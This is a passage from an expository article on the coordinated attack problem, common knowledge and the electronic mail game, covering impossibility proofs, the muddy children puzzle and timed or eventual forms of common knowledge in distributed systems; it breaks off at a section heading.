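# Coordination failure without common knowledge: the coordinated attack problem and the electronic mail game

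## Knowledge, common knowledge and coordination

In the coordinated attack problem, which computer scientists also call the two generals' problem, two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time they will win, but if only one attacks it will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him, and they can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost in the dark or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, suppose that the messenger happens to get through every time, and ask how long the generals will need to coordinate an attack.

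The two generals can never coordinate their attack, however many messages arrive, even though neither makes a mistake and both want the same thing. They communicate over a lossy channel, on which any message may fail to arrive without the sender finding out, so neither general fully knows what the other knows. In a closely related puzzle from game theory, the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, the players would accept some risk but, on his analysis, still fail to act together after a long run of messages has got through.

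### Coordination games

Game theorists describe a situation like the generals' with a table of payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each agent. Two agents, A and B, each choose between a joint action (here, attacking) and a safe action (staying in camp) without seeing the other's choice. Each gains M if both take the joint action, and an agent who takes it alone loses L. Both M and L are greater than zero. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

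| | B attacks | B stays in camp |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | M, M | −L, 0 |
| **A stays in camp** | 0, −L | 0, 0 |

In a coordination game like this one, each agent does best by fitting his choice to the other's, and the choices can fit in more than one way. The philosopher David Lewis had a stricter notion, pure coordination, in which both agents get the same payoff at every outcome. The generals' game is not quite one of pure coordination, because if only one general attacks, he suffers a loss and the one who stays in camp does not.

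A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent would do better by changing only his own. The game in the table has two equilibria in which neither agent chooses at random. Both attacking is an equilibrium because an agent who stayed in camp instead would give up M, and both staying in camp is an equilibrium because an agent who attacked alone would lose L. Both agents prefer the first, but both outcomes satisfy the definition, and an agent who expects the other to stay in camp does better by staying too.

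In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) and most of game theory, an agent is rational if she chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given what she knows. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If A thinks that B will attack with probability p, attacking has an expected payoff of pM − (1 − p)L, against 0 for staying in camp, so A should attack if p is greater than L/(M + L). With M = 10 and L = 30, the threshold is 0.75. A then expects to gain 6 by attacking if 90 per cent confident that B will attack, but to lose 10 if only 50 per cent confident.

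The generals in the story set a stricter standard than this. Whatever M and L are, each will attack only if certain that the other will too. The difference matters because proving that nobody can be certain does not prove that nobody should take the chance.

To find p, A has to estimate what B will do, and B, who faces the same table, has to estimate what A will do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each has to guess where the other will look, and each guess depends on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the example with a couple named Liz and Robert in a store with four floors. Robert should try the second floor only if he thinks it likely enough that Liz will go there. She will go only if she thinks it likely enough that he will, so he needs an expectation about her expectation, then one about her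 expectation of his, and so on with no natural stopping place. Common knowledge that both are heading for the second floor would give each of them a decisive reason to go.

### Knowledge

Computer science and game theory share a definition of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every possible situation that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. She cannot tell two situations apart if she has seen and received the same things in both.

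*Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000) uses the throw of a die to introduce the game theorist's notation. If the die shows 3 and an agent hears only whether the number is odd or even, she cannot tell whether it is 1, 3 or 5. She knows that the number is odd and that it is not 6, since both are true in all three cases, but she does not know that it is 3.

An hour after sending his messenger, General A cannot tell whether the messenger has reached General B or been caught by the enemy, because A would have seen the same things in either case. So A does not know that B has the message, even if B does have it. The message's arrival is B's private observation, something one agent has seen and the other has not.

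Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, because the actual situation is always among those she has to consider. Confidence short of certainty is not knowledge, however well founded. A may think it 99 per cent likely that his messenger arrived, and be right, but still not know it. Koessler notes that when the set of possible states is finite, knowing something is equivalent to giving it probability one.

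### Mutual and common knowledge

What one agent knows is itself a fact that another agent may or may not know. Something is mutual knowledge of level 1 if everyone knows it, of level 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every level. This is far more demanding than the ordinary sense of the term, in which any fact that one could look up in an encyclopedia is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone knows φ" and E²φ for "everyone knows Eφ", and continue in the same way for higher levels, so common knowledge, Cφ, is the infinite conjunction Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ ….

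Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, uses examples from the philosopher Dan Greco to distinguish levels of mutual knowledge. A professor asks each student in a class to write down the name of a US state. If they all write the same one, and it is not the state they are in, each gets $10; otherwise nobody gets anything. If she first tells the whole class aloud that she grew up in Maine and that it is lovely in the fall, everyone has an obvious answer. Suppose instead that she whispers this to each student in turn and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student then knows that she grew up in Maine, which makes it mutual knowledge of level 1, but this doesn't help them coordinate because each thinks the others don't know it.

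The teacher could instead whisper to each student that she is telling everybody about Maine, but that only this student is hearing that everybody knows. The fact is then mutual knowledge of level 2. Each student knows that her classmates know about Maine, but she also believes that each of them thinks nobody else was told, so she still has no reason to expect them to write "Maine". Adding another clause to the whisper produces level 3, but the same problem recurs one level up. For any level, there is a whisper that produces mutual knowledge of that level and no higher. The announcement to the whole class produces mutual knowledge of every level, provided that the students are ideal reasoners and all take it in.

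### The muddy children

Greco's whispers work partly by deceiving the students, but an older puzzle gets the same effect without deceit. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. They all say no the first k − 1 times, and the muddy ones say yes the k-th time.

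Two children, Alice and Bob, are both muddy. Each sees the other's mud, so each knows that at least one of them is muddy even before the father announces it. But without the announcement, both would keep answering no however many times he asked his question.

Alice cannot tell the actual situation, in which both are muddy, from one in which only Bob is. If only Bob were muddy, he could not tell that from a situation in which nobody is, where "at least one of you is muddy" is false. So the fact fails in a situation two steps from the actual one, where the first step goes through Alice's ignorance and the second through the ignorance she has to allow for in Bob. The fact is mutual knowledge of level 1 because no single step leads to a situation where it fails, but level 2 is missing because two steps do.

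Halpern and Moses show that this method is general. A fact is mutual knowledge of level n exactly when it holds in every situation that a chain of n such steps can reach, and common knowledge exactly when it holds in every situation that any finite chain can reach. With k muddy children, each step can change one child from muddy to clean, so k steps can lead to the situation in which everyone is clean. Before the father speaks, the fact that someone is muddy is therefore mutual knowledge of level k − 1 but no higher.

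His public announcement rules out the case in which both children are clean. No chain of what one child thinks the other considers possible can now lead to that case. The fact that at least one child is muddy, which everyone already knew, becomes common knowledge. If only Bob were muddy, he would see that Alice is clean and answer yes to the first question. He answers no, so Alice concludes that both are muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and both answer yes to the second question. A third muddy child would add one more round.

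The father's statement has this effect only because he makes it in front of all the children. Halpern and Moses point out that it would not have helped at all if he had told each child privately, without the others noticing. It also matters that the statement is true. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* discuss, a cook tells a table of diners that at least one of them has barbecue sauce on her face. If he is lying and everyone is clean, each diner who trusts him sees only clean faces around her and concludes that her own must be messy, so they all wipe their faces at once.

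The children do not strictly need common knowledge, since level k knowledge is enough for k muddy children to work out that they are muddy. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) contrast this puzzle with the generals' problem, where no finite level is enough for a coordinated attack.

Halpern and Moses describe two ways a group can gain common knowledge, both drawn from Clark and Marshall's work on how people understand one another in conversation. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means. The other is being present together when something happens. For computers on a network, the first way covers whatever their designers built into them beforehand. This includes the protocol, a rule known to all parties that determines what each sends and does given what it has seen and received. Similarly,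 generals who agree on their signals before parting have common knowledge of those signals. Once apart, they cannot use the second way, because a messenger can inform only one general at a time and the other does not see him arrive.

### Perfect reasoners

In discussions of these puzzles, a perfect reasoner is an agent who makes no errors of logic or probability but has no access to facts she has not observed. Koessler sets out the assumptions behind her error-free reasoning. She knows every logical consequence of what she knows, and whatever she knows is true. If she knows something, she knows that she knows it, and if she does not know it, she knows that too. Koessler calls the last of these assumptions the most restrictive, and reports a result of Shin and Williamson that the knowledge of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can satisfy the others but not this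 one. This model of knowledge also assumes what Koessler, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a small world, in which the agents could list every possibility in advance and nothing unforeseen can happen. That seems a fair simplification for two generals, one message and a short list of ways it can go astray.

The second half of the definition matters more here. In Koessler's account, isolated agents cannot learn by thinking, because a perfect reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that her observations allow. Agents learn by receiving messages or by observing the world and one another. General A therefore cannot find out whether his messenger arrived just by thinking about it.

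Assuming perfect reasoners also rules out an easy explanation of failure, that people quickly lose track of nested thoughts. Lederman cites experiments in which subjects were essentially at chance in remembering reports that involved six nested attitudes, of the kind "she thinks that he believes that she wants...". Real officers might fail to coordinate for this reason. Perfect reasoners handle the six-hundredth level as easily as the second, so if two of them fail, the reason must lie in what they have observed and how much is at stake.

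Each agent must also know that she is dealing with another perfect reasoner, and longer arguments need more levels of this knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two games in which the players move in turn. In the game with two moves, the first player can work out what to do if she knows the payoffs and knows that the second player is rational. In the game with four moves, she also has to know what the second player knows about the first player's rationality. Analysts of the generals and of the electronic mail game usually assume from the start that the agents' rationality and the rules are common knowledge. The remaining uncertainty is about what each agent has privately observed, including which messages arrived.

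### Where the problem came from

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if each knows what to expect of the others. Lewis gave the first full philosophical account of common knowledge in his 1969 book on convention, and the economist Robert Aumann formalised the concept in 1976.

The coordinated attack problem came from work on computer networks. Akkoyunlu, Ekanandham and Huber (1975) published it first, in *Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications*, with two groups of gangsters instead of armies. Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, changed the gangsters to generals, and Yemini and Cohen (1979) gave a detailed proof that no protocol can solve the problem. Their proof did not explicitly use the concept of knowledge. Halpern and Moses connected the two in a 1984 conference paper, which they expanded into a journal article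 in 1990. Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, replaced machines that follow a protocol with players who decide for themselves whether the risk is worth taking.

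## The coordinated attack problem

Gray turned the gangsters into generals when he was writing about databases, where the same difficulty arises. Suppose a customer moves money from an account on one of a bank's computers to an account on another. Either both computers must record the transfer or neither should, and the link between them can fail at any moment. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, call coordinated attack the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. A proof of unsolvability must cover every possible protocol, so it needs a more precise statement of the problem than the story provides.

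### The exact requirements

Each general starts the night either willing or unwilling to attack, and only he knows which. The generals then exchange messages for R rounds. In each round, each general sends the other one message, which either arrives by the end of the round or is lost. Any or all of the messages may be lost. After round R, each general irrevocably decides whether to attack or stay in camp.

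The generals follow the protocol, tell the truth and never desert. The protocol is deterministic, so a general's actions depend only on what that general has seen and received. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also let every message include everything its sender has seen so far, so the generals cannot fail merely because they told each other too little.

A protocol solves the problem if it meets three requirements in every possible case:

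- Validity: if either general is unwilling, neither attacks. If both are willing and every message arrives, both attack.
- Agreement: both generals make the same decision.
- Termination: each general has decided by the end of round R.

Validity excludes trivial solutions. Without it, the generals could satisfy the other two requirements by never attacking or by always attacking. Aspnes (2026), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, points out that the first half of validity is natural for databases, where no computer should commit to a transaction that another wants to abort.

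Validity implies that neither general attacks if no message arrives. Suppose A is willing to attack but hears nothing all night. B may be unwilling, in which case A must stay in camp. A can't tell whether B is willing, so he must stay in camp even if B is. The same argument applies to B. Halpern and Moses assume this in their version of the story, in which the two divisions have no plan to attack until they communicate.

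### Removing the last message

The obvious approach is to confirm that each message arrived. A sends "Let's attack at dawn", but he will not attack unless he knows that B received it, so B sends a confirmation. B now knows that A will attack only if the confirmation arrives, so B needs a confirmation of his confirmation. The sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived, and Halpern and Moses conclude that no fixed number of confirmations is enough.

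That argument rules out only one family of protocols. To rule out all of them, we assume that some protocol meets the three requirements and remove its messages one at a time, starting from the end. The table shows this for two willing generals and two rounds. A1 and A2 are the messages A sends in rounds 1 and 2, and B1 and B2 are B's.

| Case | Messages that arrive | Who cannot tell this case from the previous one | What follows |
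|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | | Both attack, by validity |
| 1 | A1, B1, A2 | B | B still attacks, so A must |
| 2 | A1, B1 | A | A still attacks, so B must |
| 3 | A1 | B | B still attacks, so A must |
| 4 | None | A | A still attacks, so B must |

In case 0 every message arrives, so validity requires both generals to attack. Case 1 is the same except that B2 is lost. B sent B2 in the final round and cannot learn that it was lost, so he has the same information as in case 0 and attacks. A knows that a message is missing, but agreement requires him to attack too.

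In case 2, the channel also loses A2, and this time A notices no difference. In case 3, it also loses B1, which B sent in the first round. A could have reported the loss in round 2, but A2 does not arrive either, so B again attacks as before. The removals have to start from the end because a later message that got through might reveal the loss. Case 4 removes A1 in the same way. Both generals now attack although neither has received a message from the other, which validity forbids. Therefore, no protocol can meet all three requirements.

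With R rounds there are 2R messages to remove, so a later deadline makes the chain of cases longer but does not break it.

Aspnes proves the result from a weaker form of validity. He requires the generals to do what they both want only when they agree and every message arrives. Otherwise they may attack or not, as long as they do the same thing. Case 4 is then permissible, so he extends the chain. He first makes B unwilling while no messages arrive. A cannot tell, so A still attacks, and B must too. He then makes A unwilling as well. B cannot tell, so both still attack. Finally, he restores the messages one at a time in the opposite order. The chain ends with two unwilling generals who have received every message and both attack, which the weaker requirement forbids.

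A general's default action is what he does when he has heard nothing. Each link in the extended chain relied only on the requirements that the generals agree and that each of them decide. Under any protocol that guarantees agreement by a deadline, both generals therefore take the default action in every case, whatever they want and whichever messages arrive.

Halpern and Moses call the impossibility a folk theorem of operating systems theory. Yemini and Cohen's proof similarly worked backwards through cases, but they complained that proofs about protocols were difficult and cumbersome. They expected proper formal tools to make this one shorter and more convincing.

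Case 4 matters even though every messenger gets through on the night of the story and both generals know they are not in case 4. This is because what a general should do depends on what he cannot rule out, and the possibilities form a chain, as with the muddy children. In case 0, B has to allow for case 1, in which A would have to allow for case 2, and so on down to case 4.

### The proof from common knowledge

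Halpern and Moses turned this observation into a second proof. They first show that if a protocol guarantees agreement, then whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

Let ψ stand for "both generals are attacking", and suppose that ψ is true. In any situation that A cannot distinguish from the actual one, he has seen the same things, so he attacks there too. By agreement, B also attacks there. So ψ is true in every such situation, which by definition means that A knows ψ. The same reasoning applies to B. So whenever ψ is true, everyone knows it, or in symbols Eψ.

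This holds in every situation that can arise under the protocol, including all those the generals consider possible. Since ψ is true in every situation they consider possible, everyone also knows ψ in each of those situations. Everyone therefore knows that everyone knows ψ, which is E²ψ. Repeating the step gives E³ψ and every higher level, so ψ is common knowledge.

The other half of the proof is that messages on a lossy channel cannot create common knowledge of an attack. This half depends on the generals being able to gain or lose common knowledge only together. If a fact is common knowledge, each general knows that it is. So if one general has seen and received the same things in two situations, the fact is common knowledge in both or in neither.

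Take any night and any time during it, and remove the last message that had arrived by then. The sender has seen the same things as before, so the same facts are common knowledge. Remove the next message, and continue until none are left. Whatever is common knowledge at that time would therefore also have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. But if no message arrives, nobody attacks, so ψ is false and cannot be common knowledge. It follows that ψ is never common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses obtain the corollary that any correct protocol guarantees that neither side ever attacks. This is consistent with their requirements, which do not oblige the generals to attack when all goes well.

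When A's first message arrives, B knows that A wants to attack. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows this. Each delivery adds at most one level of mutual knowledge about A's wishes, so with enough messengers the generals can reach any finite level, but never common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses also identify the property of the channel that causes the problem, which is that communication is not guaranteed. They define this by two conditions. First, at any moment, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive. Second, an agent who has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either. The argument that removes messages uses only the second condition, so the result extends to channels that deliver every message but may take arbitrarily long.

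### Changing the assumptions

#### A plan made in advance

Some new facts can still become common knowledge under the theorem. Halpern and Moses give the example of a clock that everyone can read. At 5 o'clock, it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock, without any messages. Generals who agreed before parting to attack at dawn can therefore do so in perfect coordination. Aspnes explicitly says that no protocol guarantees agreement unless the outcome is predetermined.

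Such a plan gives up validity, since the generals will attack even if one of them becomes unwilling during the night. Suppose A sees enemy reinforcements arrive at midnight. Attacking is now the default, and by the argument from the extended chain, a protocol that guarantees agreement can never let him call off the attack. Cancelling is as hard as arranging the attack was in the original problem. The generals can make their plan depend on the time, which both can read, but not on something only one of them observes.

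#### No deadline

Aspnes explains why it makes no difference to require only that each general decide eventually, instead of fixing the deadline R in advance. Each message either arrives or does not, so each round has finitely many possible outcomes, and the possible histories form a tree with finitely many branches at each point. If every path through this tree ends, König's lemma implies that there is a longest path, and its length can serve as R.

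Halpern and Moses relax the problem much further. They let a general wait forever if he never hears enough, and instead of simultaneous attacks they require only that if one general attacks, the other eventually does too. Even this requirement can be met only if neither general ever attacks.

Their proof uses a weaker form of common knowledge, but it still works by removing the last message. Suppose both generals attack. Only finitely many messages have arrived by the time the later one does. Imagine that the channel had failed just before the last of these arrived, and never recovered. The sender of that message would have seen the same things up to the time of the later attack, so he would still have attacked. The other general would then have to attack eventually, perhaps years later, and at least one fewer message would have arrived in total. Repeating the argument leads to an attack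 after no messages have arrived.

Waiting is less harmful to a bank than to an army. If the link is certain to recover, a computer can leave a transfer pending and complete it later. But if one general attacks while the other is still waiting for a message, they lose the battle.

#### A limit on the losses

The problem becomes easy if it is common knowledge that the channel can lose at most f messages in the whole night. Each general states whether he is willing in each of f + 1 rounds, so at least one copy of his statement must arrive. Both generals then know whether both are willing, and they attack if so. For example, if the channel can lose at most three messages, four rounds are enough. All three requirements hold because the chain of cases breaks after f removals, when losing one more message would lead to a case that both generals know to be impossible.

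This needs a firm limit on how many messages can be lost. If a channel has never lost more than three messages in a night, that is some reason to expect it won't lose four, but it still could.

### The Byzantine generals problem

A limit on the number of failures also makes the similarly named Byzantine generals problem solvable. In that problem the messengers are reliable, but some of the generals are traitors, who may send any messages they like, including different ones to different colleagues. The loyal generals must still reach the same decision. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson note that solutions exist when the participants act in synchronised rounds. According to Aspnes, if up to f of n generals are traitors, the loyal ones can reach agreement in f + 1 rounds provided that f is less than n/3. With three generals, even one traitor is too many, because he can tell each loyal general that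 the other is lying, and neither can work out whom to believe. If the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, they can cope with more traitors. Signatures would not help in the coordinated attack problem, where the generals already believe every message they receive but lack a way to find out whether the messages they sent arrived.

### Guarantees and high probabilities

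The theorem rules out a guarantee of a coordinated attack. A protocol counts as a failure if there is any possible case, however improbable, in which only one general attacks. Real generals might accept a high probability of coordination instead. Halpern and Moses observe that a protocol can ensure that if one general attacks, the other very probably will too, given suitable assumptions about how likely messages are to arrive, though they leave the details to the reader.

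In a simple version, A sends ten messengers and attacks at dawn whatever happens, while B, whom A knows to be willing, attacks if at least one messenger reaches him. If the enemy catches each messenger with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the probability that A attacks alone is one in ten billion. A can therefore be far more confident that B will attack than the 75 per cent he needed with the payoffs used earlier. B attacks only if he knows that A will attack too.

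This protocol still violates agreement, as removing the messages one by one shows. As long as at least one of the ten messengers arrives, both generals attack. If all ten are lost, A cannot tell and still attacks, while B has heard nothing and stays in camp. Any protocol that meets the other two requirements must violate agreement in at least one case along its own chain of cases. Its designers can choose which case, and can try to make it as unlikely as possible.

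## Uncertain delivery times and weaker forms of common knowledge

Two agents can fail to reach common knowledge even on a channel that never loses a message, simply because they are unsure exactly when messages arrive. This is true however small the uncertainty is.

### A message that takes no time or one second

In an example from Halpern and Moses, every message from A reaches B either immediately or exactly one second later, and this is common knowledge. At noon, A sends B a message that does not mention the time. It arrives immediately, so B knows at noon that A has sent it.

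The message might have taken a second, so A cannot be sure that B has it until 12:00:01. B can't tell whether A sent it at noon or a second earlier, so he too has to wait until 12:00:01 before he knows that A is sure. But A must also allow for the possibility that the message reached B at 12:00:01, in which case B would have to wait until 12:00:02. A therefore needs two seconds to know that B knows that A knows that B has the message. Each further "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so after an hour they have 3,600 of these but still don't have common knowledge.

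The possibilities form a chain, as they did for the generals:

| Case | A sends at | B receives at | Who cannot tell this case from the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | |
| 1 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:01 | A |
| 2 | 12:00:01 | 12:00:01 | B |
| 3 | 12:00:01 | 12:00:02 | A |
| 4 | 12:00:02 | 12:00:02 | B |

A knows when he sent the message and B knows when he received it, but neither knows the other's time. However long they wait, the chain leads to a case in which A has not sent anything yet. At one o'clock, reaching that case takes a little over 7,200 steps. Fagin and colleagues point out that the size of the delay makes no difference, since even if the message took at most a nanosecond, A and B would gain levels of knowledge much faster but would still never have them all.

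Replying does not help if the agents' clocks may also disagree. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, consider a long exchange in which each message takes one or two seconds. A's messages might take one second and B's two, or the reverse. A can't tell which, because he gets each answer after three seconds in both cases. B can't tell either, because the only difference for him is that everything happens one second later when A's messages are slow. Suppose that something became common knowledge at a certain moment when A's messages are fast. When they are slow, A would know at that same moment that it was common knowledge, but B would be a second behind and would not know yet. This is a contradiction, because either both agents know that something is common knowledge or neither does.

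### Why exact simultaneity matters

Common knowledge fails here because the delay is uncertain, and even a long delay does no harm if its length is certain. If every message took exactly one day, A's message would become common knowledge a day after he sent it. A shared clock also solves the problem, provided that A writes the sending time on his message. The time is then common knowledge, so at 12:00:01 it is common knowledge that any message sent at noon has arrived, even though A still doesn't know whether his message took a second or no time.

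Both remedies work because they create a moment when A's knowledge and B's change together. As in the proof about the generals, the agents can gain common knowledge only at the same instant. When the message is undated and its delay is uncertain, there is no such moment.

The infinite number of levels in the definition does not explain why common knowledge is unattainable. Fagin and colleagues show this by considering agents that, like real computers, have only finitely many internal states. For such agents, common knowledge is equivalent to mutual knowledge of some sufficiently high finite level, which they cannot reach either.

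In practice, the difference between two clocks and the time a message takes are always somewhat uncertain. Halpern and Moses call this temporal imprecision, and prove that where it exists, a fact that was not common knowledge from the start can never become common knowledge. This applies to people as well. The muddy children take in their father's words at very slightly different moments, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses note that the same is true of a deal that two people seal with a handshake, and of anything said in a video meeting.

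People and computers reach agreements all the time, even though simultaneous action requires common knowledge and common knowledge apparently cannot arise. The economists Arrow, Aumann and Kurz called this the Halpern–Moses problem in 1987, and others have called it a paradox.

### Treating the delay as negligible

Whether a fact becomes common knowledge depends on how finely the model measures time. Fagin and colleagues imagine that each muddy child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what anyone says. The children never have common knowledge of the father's statement in a model that counts milliseconds, but they do in one that counts only rounds of questions and answers. The children give the same answers in both models, so the simpler one is good enough for the puzzle, though it would not be if they had to answer at exactly the same instant.

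Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge. In the one-second example, A could assume common knowledge when sending the message and B when receiving it. Halpern and Moses observe that A would then be wrong for at most a second. They consider such an assumption safe if the agents could never observe anything that contradicts it. But even a brief error can matter if someone has to act during it. When two sites of a database record the same transaction at slightly different times, there is a "window of vulnerability" in which their records conflict.

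### Common knowledge within a window, eventually, or by timestamp

Many joint tasks don't require exact simultaneity. To find out what they do require, Halpern and Moses start from another way of defining common knowledge. After the father speaks, the children do not learn infinitely many facts one at a time. They enter a state S in which every child knows both that someone is muddy and that S holds. If m stands for "someone is muddy" and E again means "everyone knows", then

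S = E(m ∧ S).

Common knowledge of m is the weakest state that satisfies this equation. Replacing E with a weaker condition produces a weaker form of common knowledge, and each form supports a different kind of joint action.

| Form of common knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows" | Joint action it supports | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a window of length w | Everyone comes to know at some point in a period of length w that includes the present | Both act within w of each other | A channel that delivers every message within w |
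| Eventual | Everyone knows at some time, past, present or future | If one acts, the other does too, sooner or later | A channel that delivers every message, however late |
| Timestamped | Everyone knows when his own clock reads T | Each acts when his own clock reads T | Dated messages, with known limits on the delay and on clock error |

If messages take at most a second, A can attack as he sends the order and B can attack when he receives it. They will attack within a second of each other, and each knows this when he attacks. If there is no limit on the delay, both will still attack eventually under the same plan, but no plan that relies on messages over such a channel can guarantee that they attack within an hour, or even a year, of each other.

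For the timestamped form, suppose that messages take at most one second and the two clocks differ by at most two. A writes in his message that he is sending it at 12:00:00 by his clock and that it will arrive by 12:00:03 on both clocks. When his own clock reads 12:00:03, each agent knows that A sent the message, and knows that the other knows it when the other's clock reads 12:00:03. This is ordinary common knowledge if the clocks agree exactly, and common knowledge within a two-second window if they may be two seconds apart. An authorisation that expires at a stated time relies on the same principle, since each side can tell from its own clock when the authorisation has lapsed.

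None of these forms helps the generals on a lossy channel, where they cannot guarantee even that both will eventually attack. But they can both learn, within a fixed time of each other, that the channel has failed. Halpern and Moses describe two agents with synchronised clocks who each send "OK" at regular intervals and stop as soon as an expected message is missing. If one of A's messages is lost, B notices and stops sending, and A notices the silence one interval later. The agents could use this to act within one interval of each other when the link breaks, but they could not choose when to act, and a single lost message would trigger the action.

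### Common knowledge tied to events

Gonczarowski and Moses propose changing the definition of common knowledge. Their definition is based on what A and B each know when a particular event happens to him, rather than on what they know at the same moment. For example, a fact is common knowledge between A as he sends a message and B as he receives it if both events happen and, at his own event, each knows the fact, knows that the other knows it at the other event, and so on through every level. When knowledge does not change over time, this is equivalent to the traditional definition.

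In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note. If pigeons always arrive, the note's content is common knowledge between the sender when she releases the bird and the recipient when he reads it, even though these events are hours apart.

They prove that sending and receiving a message make its content common knowledge in this sense exactly when the two events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. Fagin and colleagues had already used this condition to define eventual coordination. The new definition also lets us specify the events, so the agents can have common knowledge of the events' timing as well, for instance that both will happen before a deadline.

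The definition also preserves a theorem that Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same probabilities, it cannot be common knowledge between them that they now assign different probabilities to the same fact. Gonczarowski and Moses prove this for their definition, but only for facts that do not change with time. If A is certain on Monday that it is raining, and B is certain on Tuesday, when he gets A's letter, that it is not, they do not disagree, because each is certain about the weather on a different day.

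#### Coordinated-attack games

Suppose two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are good, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. If they waited for common knowledge in the traditional sense, they would not start preparing before sundown. But in one equilibrium, the sender starts preparing when the emissary leaves, and the recipient starts when the emissary arrives.

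Gonczarowski and Moses generalise this to a family of games with periods numbered 0 to 99, in which each player may irrevocably commit to attacking. The attack succeeds only if conditions are good, A commits by period 49 and B commits by period 99. Each player gets 1 if the attack succeeds, suffers a loss if it fails, and gets 0 if nobody commits.

In one of these games, A's messages take 50 or 51 periods, so B cannot learn about the conditions until after A's deadline. A can still commit safely because a message sent at the start is certain to reach B in time. In another, A's messages take from 1 to 100 periods, and some arrive too late to be useful, while B's replies take at most 3. B commits only if A's message arrives early enough for a reply to reach A by his deadline, and A commits only if he gets that reply. One confirmation is enough because B, unlike the original generals, can be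 certain it will arrive.

If a failed attack brings an infinite loss, the same rule gives the best equilibrium in every game of the family. The players tell each other everything they have observed, and each commits as soon as it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both can commit in time. They can gain from the game only if such common knowledge is possible. Gonczarowski and Moses remark that a similar result holds for finite losses, with belief of at least some probability p in place of knowledge.

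#### The electronic mail game

Under the new definition, the players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game still lack common knowledge. Any message may be lost, so A may send one that B never receives, which means that sending and receiving do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a defect. People on a video call behave just as they would with common knowledge, which suggests that the traditional definition is too strict for them. Rubinstein's players do not behave this way, so a definition under which they had common knowledge would be too weak. Friedenberg and Halpern's related concept of action-stamped common belief, which concerns what each agent believes if and when he acts, does apply to the electronic mail game.

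This seems a convincing answer to the puzzle about delays, but it leaves the coordinated attack problem as hard as before. It also doesn't help agents who have to act at exactly the same time, for whom the traditional definition remains the right one.

### What shared clocks save and what clock error costs

If A and B share a clock and delays are limited, A can learn that B has his message just by waiting. Livshits and Moses (2023), in *Probable Approximate Coordination*, calculate how much time clocks can save when a large group must act in a fixed order, though members may also act simultaneously. In their model, delays are random and have no upper limit, but every message eventually arrives. The average delay in the example below is one second.

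Without a clock, the agents can guarantee the order by passing a message down the line, with each agent acting when he receives it. With 99 agents, this takes 99 seconds on average. If they share a clock, a supervisor can instead send a message to everyone at once, and they all act 12 seconds later. This is 87 seconds faster on average, but there is a chance of less than one in a thousand that at least one message arrives late.

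If the agents have only their own unsynchronised clocks, they can estimate the starting time. Each agent forwards the supervisor's message to all the others and averages the arrival times of the copies he receives. In a large group, the estimates are very probably accurate to within (ln n)/√n seconds, where n is the number of copies. Some clocks will be slightly ahead of others, so the agents can't safely aim for the same moment, and each waits longer than the agent before him by twice the possible error.

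For 500 agents and a 99.9 per cent chance that every message arrives in time, the formulas of Livshits and Moses give a waiting time of about 13 seconds with a shared clock and 316 seconds with estimated clocks. Passing a message down the line would take 500 seconds on average. About 278 of the 316 seconds come from spacing out agents whose clocks may be wrong by little more than a quarter of a second.

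Clock error is a much smaller problem for two agents. In the timestamp example, an error of up to two seconds made A and B wait two seconds longer and could leave their actions two seconds apart. A delay with no upper limit is more serious, because a message may arrive later than whatever time the agents choose.

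## How small the chance of disagreement can be made

Protocols can make disagreement unlikely on a lossy channel, but none can guarantee agreement. How small the probability of disagreement can be made depends on why messages fail to arrive. Almeida (2013), in *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures*, points out that any claim about this probability has to specify the scenarios it covers, such as the average or worst case. Two generals can reduce it to one in a thousand in three rounds if each message independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If an opponent picks which messages fail, the lowest probability of disagreement they can guarantee in three rounds is one in three.

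### A random key

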